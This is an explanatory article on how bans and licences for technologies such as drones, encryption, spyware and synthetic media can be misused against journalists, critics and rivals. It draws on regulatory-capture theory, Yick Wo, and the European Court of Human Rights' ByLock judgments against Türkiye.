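# How bans and licences for a technology can be turned against journalists, critics and rivals

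## What does it mean to turn a technology ban against others?

Governments ban or license many technologies that can do harm, including encryption, drones, spyware, synthetic media and advanced artificial intelligence. Officials and companies sometimes use these rules against reporters, opponents or competitors. In August 2014, during protests over a police killing in Ferguson, Missouri, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed more than 37 square miles of airspace at the request of the county police, who cited gunfire at one of their helicopters. News helicopters kept their distance. The Associated Press' *Ferguson No-Fly Zone Intended To Keep Media Away From Protests* made public recorded calls in which FAA managers said the police really wanted the media out. Both the police and the FAA denied this in the Los Angeles Times' *Officials deny Ferguson no-fly zone was designed to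 keep out media*.

A no-fly zone is an ordinary safety measure, and gunfire, if there was any, would have been a good reason for one. The police also had not evaded a rule written to control them. Whether they abused the restriction depends on why they wanted it, and people have wanted technology bans for quite different reasons.

### The terms

A dual-use technology, like a kitchen knife, has both legitimate and harmful uses. Export law uses the term more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its own rules, limits it to items with both civil and military purposes, such as lasers, navigation equipment and information-security products. The wider sense suits spyware and synthetic media better, because much of the harm people do with them is not military.

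Harmful uses of a technology are often hard to catch, so legislators frequently restrict the technology itself and then let some people keep it. The result is a prohibition regime, which consists of the law that bans or licenses the technology, the bodies that apply it and the exemptions they grant. Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, used a similar phrase for the international norms and criminal laws against piracy, slavery and drug trafficking. A regime requires more than disapproval because, as Friedrichs points out in *International drug prohibition*, somebody has to specify which substances and behaviour fall under the ban before the state can coerce anyone. For example, possessing morphine is a crime for most people but routine for a hospital pharmacist, and distinguishing the two takes a list, a police force and a set of permissions. When the permissions free the state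 itself, or a favoured firm, from a ban that binds others, the regime contains a self-exemption. The Ferguson notice had one, because it closed the area to everyone except the police and planes using the nearby airport.

Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), a case about laundry permits, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted tavern licences because the officer who grants one has to judge whether the applicant is fit to keep a tavern. The court also quoted with approval a Maryland ruling on a Baltimore ordinance that let a single official order any steam engine in the city out of use. The ordinance set no requirements for construction, location or safeguards, so an engine owner, unlike a tavern keeper, could not know even roughly what would earn him approval. The Maryland judges declared it void, remarking that favouritism and enmity are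 motives "easy of concealment and difficult to be detected and exposed".

An export control requires government permission to supply listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The EU's definition of an exporter includes researchers, people who send items electronically and people who carry them in person, such as an engineer who flies out of the EU with listed software on her laptop.

Prior restraint is a legal bar imposed on something before it is published, such as a court order that stops tomorrow's newspaper from running a story. A penalty imposed after publication, such as a libel award, is not a prior restraint. An export control that covers knowledge can also act as a prior restraint, because a researcher may have to ask permission before she shares a technical paper abroad.

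Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some violators and not to comparable others, for a reason that has no basis in the rule. For example, a traffic officer might let most speeding drivers pass but stop those with the wrong party's bumper sticker. Every driver he stops was speeding. The practice is hard to complain about because the victim usually has no defence on the facts.

Regulatory capture is the steering of a rule or regulator away from the public interest and towards the interest of a particular group, often the regulated industry. For example, taxi owners might persuade a city board to issue no new taxi licences even though passengers are queuing. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a high standard for alleging capture. The accuser should state what the public interest was, in a form that argument or evidence could refute, and show that policy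 moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to explain much of it. Profiting from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because firms also gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule benefits everybody.

It is easy to relax the standard of proof for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. The wise course, he wrote, was "to utilize it". Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted the commission would do.

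### Reversal and selective enforcement

In the strict sense, turning a ban against others means that an actor the ban is meant to restrain uses it against someone else.

A government that buys spyware could turn a ban on such software against others. The EU requires authorisation to export surveillance tools that buyers are likely to use for internal repression, and its legislators had such repressive buyers in mind. Suppose one of these governments passed its own law against intrusion software, then used it to prosecute the researcher who found the government's spyware on a reporter's phone. That would be a full reversal, because a party that such controls are meant to restrain would be using them against someone else. It would also be a full reversal if a regulated firm got its regulator to impose conditions that the firm could afford but a smaller rival could not.

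The remaining standard example is a politician who spreads fakes and then invokes a law against fakes. *Repression by Legal Means* (2024), from the German research institute GIGA, describes governments that manipulate online information to discredit their critics while passing laws against false news, and it documents charges against journalists and activists under such laws. That pairing holds for governments as a whole. To call a particular prosecution a reversal, one would also need to show that the official or office behind it had spread falsehoods. In an Indonesian case that GIGA recounts, a coordinating minister pursued two human rights activists over a YouTube video about his business interests and gold mining in Papua, and they were eventually acquitted. The account describes a powerful complainant but doesn't show him spreading fakes, so it doesn't establish a reversal.

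In the broad sense, turning a ban against others means that an official who was never the rule's target enforces it selectively. The classic case is Yick Wo's. An 1880 San Francisco ordinance forbade anyone to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the board of supervisors, the city's governing body. About 310 of the city's roughly 320 laundries were wooden, and Chinese subjects owned about 240 of the 320. Yick Wo had been in business on the same premises for 22 years. In 1884 the fire wardens had certified that his stoves and drying apparatus did not endanger his neighbours, and the health officer had approved his drains. The supervisors still refused him consent in July 1885, along with some 200 other Chinese owners. They granted every petition from owners who were not Chinese, except Mrs Mary Meagles's. Officers arrested more than 150 Chinese laundrymen, while eighty-odd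 owners who were not Chinese kept working in wooden buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered Yick Wo's release, ruling that officials deny equal protection when they apply a fair-looking law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

The fire ordinance was meant to restrain launderers, not the supervisors. Flight restrictions likewise do not exist to restrain the police, so Ferguson also belongs under the broad sense, if the recordings mean what they seem to mean.

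The distinction affects both what an accuser has to prove and which remedies work. To prove selective enforcement, the accuser has to point to similar cases that officials left alone, such as the other wooden laundries, and courts have their own tests for how similar the cases must be. To prove reversal, the accuser also has to show whom the rule's makers meant to restrain and how that actor gained control of the rule. Clear criteria would have fixed most of the problem in San Francisco, because an owner who passed inspection could have demanded his permit. They would do much less about a regulated firm that had helped to write the criteria.

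Only some regulatory capture counts as reversal. When a regulator is lenient with the firms it oversees, the public suffers, but nobody has aimed the rule at a critic or a rival. Capture becomes reversal when the regulated firms use the rule to keep others out. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists who value a good such as safety or the environment more than the public does might also capture a regulation. That would not be reversal, because no one wrote the regulation to restrain the activists.

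### What does not count as abuse

An agency does not abuse its power merely by leaving most violations alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the U.S. Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court refused to overrule it. The Court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every technical violation and must consider whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the resources to act.

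A drone regulator with six inspectors may pursue flights near airports and ignore hobbyists in fields, because danger to aircraft is a valid reason under the rule. If the inspectors pursue only hobbyists who film police stations, the staff shortage explains why they leave most flights alone, but not why they chose those hobbyists. *Heckler* gives the regulator little protection, because its presumption against judicial review covers refusals to act. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that when an agency does act, courts have something to review. Congress can also set enforcement priorities by statute, and the Court left open what judges might do about a policy of inaction so extreme that it amounts to abdication.

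Officials also make honest mistakes, and a mistaken restriction can harm a journalist as much as a malicious one, but the two differ in purpose. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to use the restrictions that the Convention permits for any purpose except the prescribed ones. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) describes the article's object as prohibiting "the misuse of power". Even a restriction with no legitimate aim is not automatically a misuse under this article. LawEuro's *Restrictions not prescribed by the Convention (Article 18)* describes how the court handled seven arrests of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Two of the arrests lacked any legitimate aim, but the judges still thought it necessary to ask whether the authorities had an identifiable ulterior purpose.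 They concluded that Russia had violated the article.

This standard is hard to meet, and it favours authorities who don't disclose their reasons. But when errors repeatedly affect the same people, they stop looking accidental. The European Court of Human Rights has relied on circumstantial evidence, including patterns of misuse against specific groups, in finding a breach.

A ban can also be harsh without being an abuse, if it applies to everyone equally. San Francisco barred public laundries in certain areas from washing or ironing between ten at night and six in the morning, a third of the day. The Supreme Court upheld that rule before it heard Yick Wo's case, because the rule bound everyone in the business alike. A total ban on private drones might likewise be foolish or far too costly without being a weapon against anyone. However, Chinese nationals owned three quarters of the city's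 laundries, so even a uniform laundry rule fell mostly on them. Legislators who wanted to hurt them could have done so without selective enforcement, by choosing what to regulate.

### Real dangers and misused rules

Fire was a real danger in San Francisco, where nine tenths of the houses were wooden, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the night-time rule a necessary precaution against it. The same justices found that the supervisors had used the permit rule out of hostility to Chinese owners, and they did not need to settle why the city had adopted the ordinance. Misuse of a rule therefore doesn't prove that somebody invented the danger. Governments accused of misuse often cite a real danger as evidence that officials enforce the rule honestly, which doesn't follow either.

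A poor fit between a rule and the danger it addresses can still be evidence of the rule's purpose. Judge Sawyer, who heard a companion case in the federal circuit court, noted that the permit rule covered an area some ten miles wide and fifteen or more long, much of it farmland and empty sand banks. He added that a guarded laundry fire in a wooden building is no more dangerous than a cooking stove. Together with the pattern of refusals, this suggested to him that the purpose was to drive the Chinese laundrymen out.

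Often both purposes are present. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia*, as Strasbourg Observers (2017) explains, the European Court asked which purpose predominated, given all the circumstances as they changed over time. According to the case summary at Lexploria, a restriction does not breach Article 18 if the prescribed purpose was the main one, even if the authorities also pursued another. A restriction can therefore pass this test despite a fair amount of bad faith. Someone who applied the test to Ferguson could accept that a person on the ground had fired at the police helicopter, and would then ask whether the gunfire or the cameras mattered more to the police.

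A rule that has been misused may still be worth keeping. GIGA documents prosecutions but still maintains that false news "certainly needs to be regulated". Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or to replace both it and the agency. The same comparison can be applied to rules that officials turn on their critics. An export control on spyware that a government has once used against a researcher may still protect more people than it harms, and in that case the part to fix is the discretion that let officials target her.

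## Why are bans and licences open to misuse?

Whoever administers a ban can stop other people from doing something, and many firms and politicians have someone they would like to stop. Economists have mostly studied the firms. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler started from the observation that the state has the power to coerce, which even its most powerful citizens lack. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit.

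### Why an industry might want a rule

Stigler argued that firms with political influence often ask for a rule rather than money because newcomers can enter a subsidised industry and share the subsidy, whereas a rule can keep them out. He thought this was why US oil refiners had obtained import quotas rather than cash. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Airlines also benefited, since the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed them, had not admitted a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to suppress a substitute for its product, as butter producers did with margarine.

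Trucks were a substitute for rail, and by the early 1930s every US state limited their weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Protecting roads can't explain this difference, because a truck of a given weight does the same damage whichever stations it serves. Across the states, Stigler found stricter limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. He also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good, though a legislature that cared only about its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on good ones. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

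His test on occupational licences gave weaker results. He expected large occupations concentrated in cities to win licensing laws earlier than others, but only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

On this theory, legislators agree to such rules because the winners care more than the losers. If a rule costs each voter a few dollars a year, few voters will spend an evening learning about it, while the industry that gains will pay for campaigns. Losers who can organise fight back. Stigler noted that occupations were less likely to be licensed if their members mostly worked for businesses, which have reason to resist licensing. It follows that the easiest targets for a technology ban are people who cannot organise against it, such as hobbyists and the founders of future start-ups. Newspapers and large rivals are harder targets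 because they know what a rule costs them and can go to court.

Stigler paid little attention to people who support a ban because they think it is right. Yandle gave them a central part in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, backed the same laws because the closures sent them customers. The two groups need not meet or approve of each other for the Baptists to supply the public reason for a law that the bootleggers profit from.

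When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, he was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He also noticed that regulators like simple rules that apply equally to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and leave regulators fewer decisions to get wrong. This preference may help explain why governments ban a tool instead of punishing the harm people do with it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". One caution in using it is that the bootleggers' profits do not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink.

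### When a rule pays a firm that it also costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways a dominant firm can hurt smaller competitors. It can cut its prices until they leave, but this means losing money now in the hope of later gains, and it loses more than they do because it sells more. It can also raise their costs. Rivals with higher costs sell less even if they stay in business, so the dominant firm can raise its price or market share immediately. Regulation is one way to raise rivals' costs. For example, a compulsory product standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

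A dominant firm can gain from a standard even if the standard raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman showed that the firm gains if, at its original output, its residual demand curve (the demand left after its rivals have sold their output) moves up by more than its average cost. In other words, the price at which it can sell that output has to rise by more than the standard costs it per unit.

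Suppose a new rule costs every firm in an industry $20 million a year, however much the firm sells. This adds $0.20 a unit for a firm that sells 100 million units and $20 a unit for a firm that sells one million. So far, the rule has cost the large firm $20 million and brought it no gain.

The rule's effect depends on how much the small firms earn. If each earns $25 million a year above its running costs, it can pay the $20 million and stay open. Making one more unit costs it no more than before, so it has no reason to cut its output. The price therefore stays the same, and the large firm is worse off. If each small firm earns only $15 million, the rule will put it out of business. Its customers will then have to find another supplier, and the large firm may be able to charge more.

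| After the rule | Price per unit | Large firm's yearly result, if it still sells 100 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms stay | No change | Loses $20 million |
| Small firms close | Rises $0.10 | Loses $10 million |
| Small firms close | Rises $0.20 | Breaks even |
| Small firms close | Rises $0.50 | Gains $30 million |

The large firm might do somewhat better than this by picking up the departed firms' customers. But if customers would rather give up the product than pay a cent more, the price cannot rise. Salop and Scheffman find that residual demand does not increase at all in that extreme case.

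A fixed cost therefore helps the large firm only by closing rivals or by discouraging new ones from starting. This is a less familiar route than it may appear. As Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, the older theory dealt mostly with variable costs, which rise with each unit sold and which work without closing anybody. Suppose a rule requires a check on every unit, and the check costs small firms *c* dollars more per unit. Let *s* be the number of units by which small firms cut their supply for each dollar they lose per unit, and *d* the number by which customers cut their purchases for each dollar added to the price. If the large firm keeps its output constant, Salop and Scheffman's model implies that

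price rise = *c* × *s* / (*s* + *d*).

If *c* is $1 and *s* equals *d*, the price rises by $0.50. If the large firm has automated the check and pays only $0.10 a unit, it gains $0.40 on each of its 100 million units, or $40 million a year, even if every small firm stays open.

Rules can burden small firms without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two American examples: the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both rules may still do more good than harm. Politics also sometimes favours small firms. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because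 small firms have more influence in a legislature than in a market.

### How much capture is there?

It is much less clear how often firms succeed at this. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed models in which firms influence officials through future jobs, selected information or threats. He judged evidence on the causes and consequences of capture to be scarce, and in the *Conclusion* to their 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly correct.

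Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so researchers who look for winners will almost certainly find some. They criticise two economists, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that US safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and on industries in the South, and called this predation. Another economist, Kip Viscusi, noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and concluded that they now valued it as a barrier against newcomers. That may be true, but the standard may also have lasted because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked it.

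Part of the disagreement is over what counts as regulatory capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that nobody has settled whether one weakened rule or one skipped inspection is enough, and that people tend to infer capture from a disaster that regulators failed to prevent.

In a famous 1927 decision, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence that established stations had quietly influenced the decision, although scholars commonly explain it that way. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, to keep costs down and reception good.

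Moss and Carpenter suspect that firms now try to weaken rules considerably more often than they try to use them to keep out rivals. This is a reason to doubt the standard story that a firm lobbying over a technology ban wants to keep out rivals. But a firm can do both at once, by winning an exemption for itself alone. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that companies sometimes try to capture AI rules, while governments use them to compete with other governments.

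### Elected governments and their opponents

In Stigler's theory, politicians supply rules to people who want them. Politicians can also use rules against their own opponents. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes elected leaders who legally remove the checks on their power. Its main case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and received 68 percent of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. His government then lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies because the most senior judges held them.

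The method is hard to object to because a retirement age is not sinister in itself. Scheppele argues that these leaders combine the worst practices of reasonably good democracies. The American habit of drawing favourable electoral districts and the German tolerance for districts of unequal size each do limited damage at home because other rules constrain them, but a leader who adopted both could steal an election.

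Her account of how such governments treat individual critics is the part most relevant to technology bans. They seldom jail a critic for long. Instead, the critic loses a job, is denied a benefit on a technicality, or can no longer use a building because of a small violation. Prosecutors may also bring nuisance charges. Most courts offer little help, because constitutions protect people against torture and censorship but rarely against an inspection. A government could use drone permits or export licences against critics in the same way it uses building codes.

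Scheppele's examples are leaders who set out to weaken courts and stay in office indefinitely. A police force or regulator that answers to independent judges is less able to misuse bans and licences. In *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, she also cautions that it would be surprising if democracies all failed through the same legal tricks.

Every law written for one technology gives an ill-intentioned government another rule to misuse. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would leave most new technology to the general law of fraud, negligence and contract, which applies to everyone regardless of political favour. He also expects large technology companies to shape any special rules. His argument is strong, but less so for harms that a court cannot remedy afterwards. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*,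 shares some of Dickinson's distrust of regulators, but accepts that free societies have a legitimate interest in constraining catastrophic misuse of new capabilities.

### Six ways to turn a rule on somebody else

Misusing a rule requires a motive, a method the rule allows, and someone with the powers to carry it out. Six methods suit technology bans particularly well, and a single law may allow several of them.

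The simplest way to misuse a ban is to exempt oneself from it. Suppose a ministry drafts a ban on camera drones over public gatherings, with an exception for the police. Under that ban, the police could still film the crowd from above, but nobody in the crowd could film them that way. This works only if the beneficiary can write the exception or get it from whoever does, and if somebody enforces the ban against everyone else. Abolishing all exceptions would be a poor remedy because many are sensible, such as one for air ambulances. It would help more if a body other than the beneficiary decided on exceptions, and based them on the conditions of the flight rather than on who is flying. A newspaper's drone can film a march as safely as a police drone if it meets the same conditions. *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, a challenge to Texas's restrictions on drone photography,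 is a relevant comparison.

Vague terms make a law easy to misuse because nearly everyone breaks it. A law that forbids "misleading" synthetic media without defining the word, for example, might cover satire, film dubbing and a retouched holiday photograph. Prosecutors could not charge all these people, so they would have to choose whom to charge, whether or not legislators intended this. They could then single out a critic, provided that judges read the term as broadly as they do. Clearer wording only partly solves the problem, because officials have the same choice under a precise rule that everybody breaks, like many speed limits. The law also has to require proof of something that is not true of most people, such as an intent to deceive a buyer or a specified injury that they caused. A satirist brought *Kohls v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's law on election deepfakes.

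A prosecutor can also treat possession of a tool as proof of another crime. For example, investigators may notice that members of an armed group use a certain encrypted messaging app, come to regard the app as a sign of membership, and eventually stop looking for other evidence. Suppose all 1,000 members of the group use the app, but so do 999,000 other people. A user picked at random then has a one in a thousand chance of being a member. If only 100 other people used the app, using it would be strong evidence of membership. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who else uses the app, and the prosecutor may be the only person in court with the list of users. This method requires no new ban, only a prosecutor who can obtain the data and a judge who accepts the inference. A judge can block it by requiring separate proof of what the accused did and intended, and by letting the defence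 examine the data. The leading example is *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, which concerned the messaging app ByLock.

Sometimes a complaint triggers action before anyone checks it. Suppose a law requires platforms to remove a fake soon after a complaint and fines them $50,000 for delay, but sets no penalty for removing something genuine. If a news clip earns a platform only a few cents, the platform will remove it even if it thinks the complaint is probably false. The complainant needs hardly any power beyond the right to complain, because the legislature's lopsided penalties give the platform, which controls the clip, a reason to remove it. If the clip concerns an election, restoring it two weeks later may be useless.

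Fast removal matters because a person whose face appears in a pornographic fake suffers more with every hour it stays up, and checking every complaint before removal would prolong that harm. It would be better to make complainants identify themselves, hold them responsible for deliberate falsehoods, notify the person who posted the clip, and restore it quickly if the complaint fails. The US Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, is the law to use for testing this balance between speed and protection against false complaints.

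A rule can create costs that only large firms can bear only if the regulator imposes the same fixed burden on everyone, small firms earn too little to pay for it, and customers will tolerate a higher price, as in the illustration above. A large firm can seek this outcome by influencing the content of the rule, but it may also benefit without doing so. Ball describes how the burden can spread even if the rule stays the same. A threshold that covers only the most advanced AI models today will soon cover many more as the technology advances, including models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Legislators can raise the threshold over time, scale the paperwork to a firm's size or pay for shared testing. However, they cannot safely exempt every small firm, because a small firm's product can be as dangerous as a large firm's. Researchers could look for effects on small firms among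 drone makers, which are subject to the US Remote ID rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity.

A licence can also protect its holder from liability. If an approved product injures somebody, the maker can cite the approval as a defence in court. This defence works only if a legislature or a court allows it, and it is most useful to a firm that can also influence the licensing body or choose a lenient one. Ball proposes deliberately creating this kind of protection for AI developers. They could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developers would receive protection from tort liability (claims for damages) when customers misuse their models.

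The bargain gives firms a reason to accept a voluntary standard, and Ball includes safeguards against certifiers who compete by being lax. But if a certifier misses a danger, someone harmed by a developer's customer may be unable to sue the developer, while an uncertified rival could still be sued over the same kind of harm. Legislators could limit the damage by ending the protection when a firm has concealed a risk or stopped following the standard, and by restricting it to the dangers the certifier examined. The spyware maker NSO Group, which sells under Israeli export licences, raises the same question about what official approval should excuse.

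## How have rules against encryption been used on journalists and dissidents?

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from Google's and Apple's stores between early 2014 and early 2016. Turkey never banned it, but after a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish courts accepted use of the app as proof of membership in an armed terrorist organisation. The authorities identified around 100,000 users. ByLock had shut down before the coup, so the terrorism law worked like a ban that nobody could obey.

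### The coup and the case against ByLock

On the night of 15 July 2016, coup plotters commanding more than 8,000 military personnel bombarded Turkey's parliament building, attacked the hotel where President Erdoğan was staying and fired on demonstrators. More than 250 people died. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania. Gülen, a former ally of Erdoğan, always denied any role, according to Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025). His movement openly ran schools and other institutions, and the authorities say it also ran a secret network inside the police, the courts and the army.

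The Turkish government had real grounds for linking ByLock to the Gülen movement, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) sets them out. The app asked for no personal details, deleted messages automatically and let two people talk only after they had added each other's codes. Gülen's private secretary was user number 49. Turkey's National Intelligence Agency reported that almost all of the roughly 15 million messages it decrypted concerned the movement's affairs. Of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret network in law enforcement, 5,922 had used ByLock. The court agreed that ByLock "was not just any ordinary commercial messaging application".

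About two thirds of those charged, 5,922 suspects, had used ByLock, but they made up only about 6 percent of the app's 100,000 identified users. Many of the other users may have belonged to the movement in some other capacity, but a prosecutor would need further evidence to show it.

### How officials drew up the list of users

In early 2016 Turkey's intelligence agency gained access to ByLock's main server, in Lithuania, by a method it has kept secret. To identify users, officials searched Turkish telecom records for subscribers who had connected to the server's nine internet addresses. A list from March 2017 covered 129,862 users. In December 2017 the authorities struck off 11,480 people, equal to nearly 9 percent of the March list, because a trap application called Purple Brain had sent their devices to the ByLock server without their knowledge. Turkey's highest criminal court had endorsed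 ByLock as evidence three months earlier.

Forensic experts disagreed about the rest of the data. Fox-IT, a Dutch company, studied the agency's technical report in 2017 and found no audit trail or hash values, which are digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes to a file. Turkut and Yıldız (2024), in *ByLock Prosecutions and the Right to Fair Trial in Turkey*, a report critical of the government, add that Fox-IT saw signs of manipulated results or screenshots. IntaForensics, a British company working for Turkey's justice ministry, concluded that a specific group had used the app.

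Defendants could not settle the matter, because courts refused to give them the raw data or send it to an independent examiner. Police officers explained that the database mixed information on many suspects. That is a fair reason not to give every defendant a copy, but it does not explain why an independent examiner could not inspect it.

### How using the app became proof of membership

To convict someone of belonging to an armed organisation under Turkish law, prosecutors must show continuous, varied and intense activity, and that the accused knew of the organisation's violent aims and wanted to further them. But in September 2017 the Court of Cassation, the highest criminal court, ruled that the date and number of a person's connections to the messaging app ByLock were enough to establish their link to the organisation. The content of the messages mattered only for working out the person's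 rank. The court reasoned that the Gülen movement had designed the app exclusively for its members, so anyone who joined the network must be a member.

This conclusion would not follow even if every user had been a follower of Gülen. The Court of Cassation itself divided the movement into seven layers and accepted that people in the lowest two might not know of its violent aims. Some suspects said ByLock had spread to the lower levels. A follower could therefore have used the app for ordinary movement business without knowingly joining an armed group.

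Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher at a state school in Kayseri, told the police he had never heard of ByLock. Telecom records showed 380 connections from his phone on six dates in October 2015. The trial court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. As supporting evidence, it cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a teachers' union and an association, all lawful at the time. The police completed a detailed report on his ByLock account almost two years after his conviction became final. It listed one message he had sent, greeting another teacher and giving his name, and one he had received, which read "Hello teacher". The account had also received forwarded emails that praised the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government.

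Turkut and Yıldız put the number of people purged or arrested over ByLock at more than 90,000, including police officers, judges, academics and housewives. The number of journalists is less clear. Courthouse News lists journalists among the groups affected by the wider purge, which also relied on other evidence. Taner Kılıç, a prominent critic who chaired Amnesty International's Turkish section, was accused of using ByLock. He denied ever having had the app, and spent more than a year in detention from June 2017.

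### The Yalçınkaya judgment

Yalçınkaya took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose 17-judge Grand Chamber ruled on 26 September 2023. According to the court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023), the judges found by 11 to 6 that Turkey had violated Article 7 of the European Convention, which forbids punishment without law. They found by 16 to 1 that it had violated his right to a fair trial under Article 6, and unanimously that it had violated his freedom of association under Article 11 by counting his union and association memberships against him.

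The majority accepted that the Turkish offence was clearly defined. They objected under Article 7 that the Turkish courts had bypassed the definition by inferring knowledge and intent automatically from use of the app, which made it nearly impossible for Yalçınkaya to clear himself. The government argued that the emergency after the coup justified its measures, but states may not suspend Article 7 even in an emergency. They may limit the right to a fair trial to some extent, but Turkey had not explained why the emergency required it to withhold the data.

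Six judges dissented on Article 7, arguing that whether app use proves membership is a question of evidence. They thought Article 7 should ensure that people can foresee whether an act is criminal, and has no bearing on how likely a court is to convict them of it. Five of the six still agreed that the trial had been unfair, so the disagreement was mostly about which rights Turkey had violated. This matters because Turkey could remedy an unfair trial by disclosing the data and letting an expert test it, but to satisfy Article 7, its courts must also establish what each accused person knew and intended.

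The Court called the problem systemic. It had about 8,500 similar applications waiting and told Turkey to take general measures to fix its courts' approach to ByLock. It voted 10 to 7 against awarding Yalçınkaya compensation for distress, partly because Turkish law allowed him to request a retrial.

In the ByLock cases, Turkish courts treated very different people alike, from senior organisers to a teacher who had sent a greeting, whereas officials in the San Francisco laundry case treated similar people differently. The Grand Chamber did not examine whether officials used ByLock to silence critics, because it had no complaint before it under Article 18, which bans restricting rights for ulterior purposes.

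### Turkey's response and the later judgments

Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, replied that the European Court was not a court of appeal and had overstepped its authority by assessing evidence, the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah reported. His complaint partly resembles the six judges' dissent on Article 7, but it is a weaker answer to the finding of an unfair trial, which 16 of the 17 judges supported.

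The Court then began to work through the pending cases. In 2025 it found violations for 239 people in one judgment. *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 'ByLock' cases*, from MLSA, a Turkish association that defends journalists, reports a far larger batch that December. *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025), a TRNEWS blog post, counts 2,420 applications, decided unanimously in four judgments. The Court had also sent Turkey another 4,800 applications for comment in September 2025. Further judgments covered 893 applicants in June 2026 and 947 in September 2026. Altogether the judgments cover roughly 4,500 people, a small fraction of those the authorities identified as ByLock users.

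On 5 May 2026 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of Şaban Yasak, who had supervised student houses for the movement in Çorum province. A Turkish court had sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. According to *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), the conviction rested on testimony from former members about his rank and code name, phone records, a bank deposit, and social-security contributions from a company linked to the movement. ByLock came up only because a witness said that he and Yasak had used it or another app to communicate.

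The government argued that this evidence was much stronger than the evidence against Yalçınkaya, and that a man of Yasak's rank must have known the organisation's true nature. In 2024, a smaller panel of the Court had unanimously found no violation of Article 7. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 11 votes to 6, according to ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), a statement from a lawyers' association that had intervened in the case. The majority reasoned that Yasak's known activities had ended in 2014, well before the coup, and that the Turkish courts had never explained how these showed he knew of the organisation's violent aims at that time. The Grand Chamber also found, by nine votes to eight, that his prison conditions were degrading.

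Judge Ní Raifeartaigh objected in dissent that the majority was using Article 7 to review proof of intent, which belongs under the right to a fair trial. Yeşil (2026), in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, sees the judgment as evidence that the fault lay in a wider judicial practice that went beyond digital evidence. This seems right, because excluding ByLock data from Turkish trials would not have helped Yasak. The courts had inferred his intent from other lawful conduct in much the same way.

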